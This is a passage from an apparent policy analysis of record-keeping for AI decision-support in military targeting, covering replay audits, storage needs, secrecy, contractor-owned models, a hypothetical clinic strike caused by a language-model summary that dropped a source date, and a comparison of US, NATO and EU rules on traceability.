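A buyer should not accept a contractor's assurance that the records are complete. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) used twelve fields to score records from tests of AI agents. Four sets of records scored between 0.458 and 0.833, and none of the records met the conditions for rerunning a decision under changed circumstances. The tests did not involve targeting, but they show how much records can differ even when the results look alike.

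The most direct test of a targeting system is to have an outsider replay past decisions:

1. During exercises, an independent team films the commander's screen and keeps the film sealed. This provides the correct answers.
2. Months later, after at least one software update, the team picks decisions at random. It draws them from weapons-release logs instead of the recording system's own index, since a decision that the system failed to record would not be in the index.
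3. An investigator who was not at the exercise receives the record only, with no help from the unit or the contractor.
4. The investigator reconstructs the screen, traces each item to its source and names the people involved. "The record does not show this" is an acceptable answer.
5. The team compares the result with the film and notes how long the work took.

The team should also tamper with a few records beforehand, for example by removing the last entries, to see whether the investigator notices. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) offers a strict model, with software that stops a replay as soon as a request is missing, out of order or different from the original. In an audit of 536 cases with three attempts each, all 6,159 reused items matched the hashes of their sources.

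The pass marks below are proposals and do not come from any existing standard.

| Measure | Proposed pass mark |
|---|---|
| Commander's screen at approval replayed correctly | 59 out of 59 decisions |
| Approver and anyone who objected correctly named | 59 out of 59 decisions |
| Displayed items traced to a source and a verification date, or marked as unknown | At least 98% |
| Deliberate tampering detected | Every case |
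| Time to replay one screen | Half within one hour, all within one working day |
| Time to trace all its sources | All within five working days |

The number 59 comes from a short calculation. If a system failed on 5% of decisions, the chance of picking 59 at random without finding a failure would be:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

A perfect result therefore gives about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1%, the team would need 299 decisions without a failure. The force should repeat the test every year and after major updates. An exercise cannot fully imitate a war, in which networks fail and tired staff take shortcuts, so the force should also sample real strikes.

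### How much storage the records need

The Iran campaign's 13,000 strikes allow a rough estimate of the storage needed. Suppose a snapshot takes 2 GB, enough for 20-minute recordings of four screens at moderate quality, plus images, documents and logs. Adding about 21 hours of drone video at 5 megabits per second brings the snapshot to 50 GB.

- without drone video: 13,000 × 2 GB = 26,000 GB = 26 TB
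- with drone video: 13,000 × 50 GB = 650,000 GB = 650 TB

The smaller archive would fit on two 20 TB hard disks and the larger on 33. Keeping three copies in different places would take 78 TB or 1,950 TB. Refused targets need records too, so the totals would double if staff refused one target for every one they approved.

These storage needs are small for a force that already stores drone video for intelligence purposes. If several strikes rely on the same video, the archive needs only one copy. Cost is therefore a weak reason to keep no snapshots, though it may be a reason to delete the full video earlier than the rest.

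### Speed and disconnected units

According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), the United States credits its decision-support systems with roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. That averages about one every 86 seconds, and a recorder must keep up with that rate without delaying urgent strikes.

The computing itself takes very little time. In Beshane's tests on a desktop-class processor, each record took about 16 milliseconds to reach permanent storage, and the prototype could handle about 240 records a second. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checks and tamper-evident records together. Those records were far smaller than 2 GB, so a targeting system should save the screen text and a list of hashes before it sends the order, and copy the larger files afterwards.

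The time it takes people is a greater burden. If reading out the main facts takes ten seconds, 340 strikes a day add nearly an hour of speech across the whole force. Reading them out is reasonable for planned attacks on buildings, but it may be too much for a unit under fire, which could record the radio traffic and add a note later.

A force also has to decide what its system should do when the recorder fails. Beshane's prototype stops if it cannot write a record. That is the right rule for a planned attack on a building, because the delay rarely endangers anyone. Troops defending themselves cannot wait for a technician, so their system should let them fire and should mark the gap in the record.

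Units without a good connection can keep snapshots locally and send the custodian only the hashes until the connection improves. Sending 2 GB over a link of one megabit per second takes about four and a half hours, but a hash is 32 bytes and takes a fraction of a second. Blycha and colleagues describe a fictional mountain rescue drone that applies its rules on board and returns the records when the link comes back. If the enemy destroys a unit before it sends its snapshots, the custodian will have proof that a record existed but not its contents.

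### Secrecy, capture and coalition data

A target file can reveal informants, intercepted calls and the quality of a force's sensors, which is a good reason to restrict who reads it but not to avoid creating it. *Who Can Say No?* proposes classifying the contents of a record but never its existence. The public could then learn how many strikes have complete records, while judges and lawyers with security clearance read the files.

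Beshane warns that a published hash does not hide a field with few possible values. If the field can only be "yes" or "no", an outsider can hash both words and see which one matches. The system should add a long random value to each field before hashing it.

Capture is a more serious danger, because a full archive at a forward headquarters would be valuable to the enemy. The unit can encrypt each snapshot with a public key, which cannot decrypt it, and keep the only decryption key at the rear. It can delete the local copy once the custodian confirms receipt. AULA would cancel a captured device's credentials so that other systems no longer accept them. These measures do not protect information that is on the screens when the headquarters is captured.

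Allies may refuse to let another country copy their intelligence. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed pointers, which identify a record held elsewhere and let an auditor verify it without publishing its contents. An auditor cannot use the pointer if the ally has deleted the record, so the intelligence-sharing agreement should set a retention period. The country whose commander approves the strike should always keep the text that appeared on its own screen. If an ally will not allow this, the commander has a reason to give the information less weight.

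### Contractors that own the software

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) warn that a supplier can change a model's behaviour through an update, and that the force may have to rely on the supplier's documents to explain an output. They propose that companies supply replaceable models while the state owns the layer around them. That layer would select the model, fix its version, log the questions and answers, and control final approval.

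The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu do not disclose the proprietary design behind it, but the division makes sense because the state can save the question, the documents, the answer and the display without access to the contractor's trade secrets. Investigators may still need the model itself, so the contract should require the company to keep each retired version for as long as any snapshot that used it is kept, or to deposit a copy with a third party. Where several companies contribute, the Singapore Consensus makes whoever runs the software connecting their systems responsible for keeping the logs consistent.

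### Defensive record-keeping and oversized logs

People behave differently when they expect an investigator to read what they write. Officers may copy a standard reason into every file, or raise doubts in person instead of in the chat. Some may avoid opening a warning, because leaving it unread looks better than overruling it. More paperwork would make these problems worse.

The system should record most facts automatically, so that staff enter only what it cannot capture, such as why someone overruled an objection. It should also log when a warning arrived, even if nobody opened it. If the rules require commanders to open warnings about a target before approving a strike, they cannot use an unread warning as an excuse. If a force punishes staff for recording honest doubts, they will soon stop recording them, so investigators should be suspicious of a unit whose files contain none.

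Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a busy system can generate millions of entries, and that an audit trail shows the order of events but not what caused them. An investigator looking into one strike can start with the snapshot, which links what was on the screen to the sources and people behind it, and use the wider logs only for information the snapshot lacks. Reviewers will need software to find patterns across thousands of strikes. If they use a language model to summarise the logs, the summary must link each statement to the original entry, or the review may lose a date, as the targeting summary did.

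### The clinic case with the record kept

Suppose the force had installed such a system before the strike on the clinic, and the summary and the score had been just as wrong.

| Time | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Day 0, 14:01 | An analyst asks the language model about the building's military significance. The retrieved database entry includes the 2019 date, and the model's answer leaves it out |
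| Day 0, 14:02 | The commander's screen shows three agreeing sources and 94%, with no date |
| Day 0, 14:04 | The commander asks in the chat who uses the building. The analyst replies that all three sources call it a weapons store |
| Day 0, 14:06 | The commander signs the snapshot, and the custodian receives its hash |
| Day 3 | The database adds the new label and keeps the old row |
| Day 11 | The contractor replaces the model and deposits the old version |
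| Day 30 | The investigator replays the screen within an hour |

The commander did not see the date, and the chat shows an attempt to find out who was in the building. These facts rule out recklessness, and a disciplinary board no longer has to guess whether a warning appeared.

The provenance graph traces all three sources to the same 2019 entry. The graph existed before the strike, but the scoring software did not use it. The version registry shows that engineers had reported four months earlier that summaries often dropped verification dates. The official in charge of the programme signed a waiver so that the system could enter service on time. The general received and opened the engineers' report.

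Command responsibility still does not apply to the general, because nobody in the targeting cell committed a crime. But the general knew of the defect and did not order staff to check dates by hand, which is strong evidence of dereliction of duty. The official's waiver is evidence against the official, and both documents help the families show that the state failed to take feasible precautions.

The investigator can also search the registry for every other target whose summary came from the same software version, including those that nobody has struck yet.

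## What present and proposed rules require

None of the main public rules on military AI clearly requires a force to save what was on a commander's screen at the moment of approval. Some do not cover decision-support software, and others cover it but call only for "traceability" or "auditability" without defining either word. How close each rule comes depends on whether it covers decision support, requires a record, specifies what the record must contain and how long it must be kept, and says who may inspect it.

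### American policy in force

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires that these weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has never had a clear definition.

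A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, but its own software may find, flag and prioritise them. The directive therefore covers target-ranking software that is part of a weapon, but generally not software that does the same ranking on a separate intelligence platform such as Maven. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said that extending the directive to mission planning would be a "big change". The directive requires weapons to be designed with technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, but even for weapons it does not list what to keep from each attack.

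The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles are broader and apply to all of the department's AI. One principle is that AI should be "traceable", meaning that the relevant personnel understand the technology and that its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit. But a contractor could meet that standard with a thorough design manual, without saving any of what the system displayed to its users.

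The traceability principle's current weight is unclear. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 put speed first and directed the department to seek contracts that allow any lawful use of a model, but it does not appear to have repealed the 2020 principles. The 2023 directive refers to those principles, so they still apply to the weapons it covers. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) still described the human-judgement rule as existing policy in July. No such directive covers decision-support software, so an official who ignored traceability there would be breaking a principle whose standing is in doubt.

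### Section 1513 of the House defence bill

The House Armed Services Committee's May draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would extend the Pentagon's policy to decision support. Section 1513 would give the Secretary of Defense a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The revised policies would have to cover AI systems, such as Maven, that are meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, including target development, the choice of weapon and recommendations to attack.

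The draft is much less precise about records. It requires the new policies to include "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability" but defines none of these terms. The Pentagon could comply by keeping a sealed copy of every screen, or by keeping a log of who signed in and when.

Congress would receive a progress report after 180 days, a briefing on the reasons for the new policies, and reports twice a year until the end of 2032. Those reports would list the systems the department had approved, restricted or suspended. They might show that a targeting system had performed badly, but not what it displayed before a particular strike. The department could keep using its current systems while it rewrote the rules.

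Section 1512 of the same draft would create a registry of the version history and performance of AI systems on the department's shared platforms. An investigator could use it to find out which model was approved for use on the day of a strike. But the section's main purpose is to get new AI systems into use within 30 days of their public release, so models would be replaced more often, and the draft does not require anyone to keep the old ones. The registry would also leave out any platform built for "a single program, system, or mission application", and the Pentagon could argue that this describes a targeting system.

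### S. 4656 and the words "technically feasible"

The most demanding of these proposals is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656, U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June. It expressly covers AI used for "intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations". Before the military could deploy such a system, an official ranked at least as high as an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that it met a list of requirements.

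One requirement is for logs and record retention "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review". This is better than the House wording because it ties the record to a purpose. In the clinic case, the surviving log showed only the commander's name and the time, and an investigator could argue that such a log was plainly insufficient. But the bill sets no retention period and does not say what the records must contain or who has a right to inspect them. The official would decide before deployment whether the records were sufficient, when no investigator had yet tried to use them. The bill also has no explicit provision for systems already deployed, so the Pentagon might say that Maven needed no new approval.

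The department would also have to document each system's known limitations and the ways it can fail, which would help in cases against superiors. If that document warned that summaries tend to drop verification dates, the official who approved the system could hardly deny knowing about the problem. A general who received the document would be in a similar position.

S. 4656 also provides for an accountable decision-maker, or a chain of them, with the power to pause or override the system. These people must have access to the information they need to understand the basis for significant outputs, "to the extent technically feasible". The qualification has a reasonable purpose, since nobody can fully explain how a neural network reached a result, and a law that demanded a full explanation might rule out useful tools. The date of a database entry, however, is easy to display. Feasibility also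 depends on how the contractor built the system. If the software discards the link between a summary and its sources, access to those sources is no longer feasible, and the design fault excuses the failure to provide it. The bill could avoid this by applying the qualification only to the model's internal workings, and not to sources, dates and warnings.

Contractors that supply the most capable models would have to report theft or tampering within 72 hours, and newly found vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. An old entry that nobody had tampered with would not clearly fall under either requirement, so the clinic's false label could lead to a strike without the contractor having to report it.

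### Other proposals in Congress

According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill would require systems to "maintain records of target selection data and logic" and the Pentagon to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would also require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

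Much of the committee's text comes from a bill that two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced on 8 June. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) links the bill to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist AI companies that insisted on safeguards. Other parts come from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, whose text on GovInfo, the government's publications site, would also require records of "human operator actions". Target data can explain why the software calculated 94%, but showing that someone dismissed a warning requires a record of people's actions. Kelly's requirement applies to autonomous weapons, though. The committee's list also includes manual control and ways to stop an engagement, which suggests it was written for weapons, so the rule on records may not cover software that only advises.

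In July, three members of the House proposed a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, Axios reported. This would catch some errors by detection software. It would not have saved the clinic, because the 2019 database entry was a non-AI source, and a commander who checked the summary against it would have found that the two agreed. People had also mislabeled the school at Minab. The rule would work much better if the second source also had to be recent and independent of the first.

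The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) makes any use of force involving an AI-enabled system "subject to human command responsibility". The phrase seems to mean that a human must be in charge, and it is distinct from the criminal doctrine of the same name.

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not ensure real control over decisions made with AI. If they are right, a record of that approval is not enough to show that a human had real control. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, had written of the Senate's efforts in July that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians.

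### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither section 1513 nor S. 4656 was law on 8 December. The Senate committee had approved its defence bill in June by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, and the House passed its version on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text. The House text of the same date is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers still had differences to settle.

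The May draft of section 1513 and the Senate committee's rule on records predate those texts, and negotiators may have kept, changed or dropped them. S. 4656 went to the Armed Services Committee on the day Gillibrand introduced it, and the committee then based its text mainly on the Coons-Reed bill. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Allies and international agreements

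Australia set out its policy settings for military AI in 2025, and its March 2026 policy provides for an accountable officer. Naming someone in advance makes it harder for everyone involved to blame someone else. But the officer will need a record to explain a particular strike, and so will anyone who accuses the officer of negligence.

NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, include "explainability and traceability". Like the American principle, this concerns whether people can understand and review an application, and does not require a file for each decision. The United States launched the similar Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Its definition of AI includes software that generates recommendations, so the declaration covers decision support. It calls for documentation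 that a state's own defence personnel can audit, and for training that reduces automation bias. It is not legally binding and gives outside investigators no right to see anything.

Governments have also held three summits on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The resulting texts are voluntary, and neither the United States nor China endorsed the one from A Coruña. According to the US Treasury Secretary, the two countries' presidents later agreed in November that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That would be a useful political commitment, but a human can take part in a decision without leaving any evidence of what they knew.

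The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on records, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk must log events automatically, and the companies and organisations that control the logs must generally keep them for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act also lists the minimum contents:

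- when each use began and ended;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input that produced a match;
- the people who verified the result.

A police force that uses such a system will have to keep this information once those parts of the Act apply, but an army that uses similar software to find people to bomb will not have to.

States discussed military AI at the United Nations in June 2026, but those discussions could not create binding rules. Separate talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons had until the end of 2026 to work out elements of a possible agreement. Those talks deal with weapons that select and engage targets themselves. An agreement confined to such weapons, even one with good rules on records, would not apply to a platform that advises a human.

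### The four questions answered

The table describes the May draft of section 1513 and the Senate committee's June text.

| Rule | Covers decision support? | Requires a record? | Contents and retention period? | Who may inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, in force | Only as part of a weapon | Auditable technology, but no file for each strike | Neither | "Relevant personnel" |
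| US "traceable" principle, standing unclear | Yes | Documentation of the system | Neither | "Relevant personnel" |
| Section 1513, not yet law | Yes | Left to the Pentagon | Neither | Not specified; Congress receives summaries |
| S. 4656, not yet law | Yes | Yes, sufficient for an investigation | Neither | Not specified |
| Senate committee's text, not yet law | Uncertain | Yes | Target selection data and logic; no known period | No known provision |
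| NATO principles, 2021 | Yes | Traceability in general terms | Neither | Left to NATO and its members |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Documentation of the system | Neither | The state's own defence personnel |
| EU AI Act | Not for exclusively military use | Only for civilian systems | Some contents, and at least six months, for civilian systems | Civilian authorities |

### Which cases would still fail

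The next table applies each rule to the strike on the clinic, assuming that the force keeps only the records the rule requires, though a force may keep better ones.

| Rule | What an investigator could count on | What might remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Nothing from the targeting platform, which is outside the directive | The commander's knowledge or recklessness, whether the belief was reasonable, and what a superior knew |
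| US "traceable" principle, NATO principles and Political Declaration | Documents about how the system works | The commander's knowledge or recklessness, and whether the belief was reasonable |
| Section 1513 | Whatever the Pentagon decided to log, perhaps only names and times | The same, and possibly what a superior knew |
| S. 4656 | A list of known faults, a named decision-maker, and logs that an official had considered sufficient | The commander's knowledge or recklessness, if the logs leave out the screen |
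| Senate committee's text, if it applies | The data and logic behind the 94% score | The commander's knowledge or recklessness, because stored data may never have been displayed |
| EU AI Act | Nothing | Everything that depends on the software's records |

The most common gap in these rules is evidence of the commander's state of mind, because most of them treat auditing as a way to check the system. A prosecutor or disciplinary board also has to examine the commander's decision. Even excellent documentation of the language model would not show whether the words "last verified in 2019" reached the commander.

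Claims against the state would be weakened least, because they depend less on who saw what. If the Senate committee's rule applied, the stored target data would probably contain the 2019 date, and the families could use it to show that the force had relied on old information.

A charge of failing to investigate and punish has a different weakness, which is that none of the military rules in the table is known to set a retention period for records. A force could therefore comply on the day of the strike and have no records left 30 days later. A superior who learned of the deaths late could then truthfully say that the evidence no longer existed.

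### The dispute over general wording

One good reason to write such rules in general terms is that a standard such as "sufficient to support investigation" can cover new software without another vote in Congress. A 2017 law listing specific records, written when Project Maven only searched drone video, might have required video frames and detection scores, but nobody would have thought to add the questions analysts put to a language model. Contractors tend to store only what a list requires, so an outdated list can mean that needed records are not kept.

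Commanders also need latitude, especially when their troops are under fire. The House draft reflects this concern and calls for requirements that are "operationally responsive" and "combat-effective". Detailed public rules might also show an enemy which files are worth stealing.

The case against general wording is that it lets the organisation under investigation decide what the words mean. An official who wants a system in service quickly can call a sparse log sufficient, and nobody will test that judgement until people have died, when it is too late to create the missing record.

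Vague duties are also hard to enforce. If a regulation requires only "appropriate traceability", a general charged with dereliction can argue that it did not oblige anyone to save what was on the screen. The same vagueness would weaken an adverse inference against the state.

The arguments for flexibility are much weaker against a rule that specifies a result than against rules that fix file formats or name particular technologies. Congress could require that, for every planned strike, an investigator outside the chain of command be able to establish what each person who approved it was shown, how old the sources were, and which warnings the system contained. That wording would have worked for the drone video of 2017 and works for the language models of 2026. The Pentagon could decide how to meet the requirement, keep the technical details classified, and write an exception for troops defending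 themselves.

The law would still need to set a minimum retention period that extends automatically once anyone alleges civilian harm. The EU's six-month minimum for civilian logs would be too short. In December 2026, more than nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had still not published its findings.
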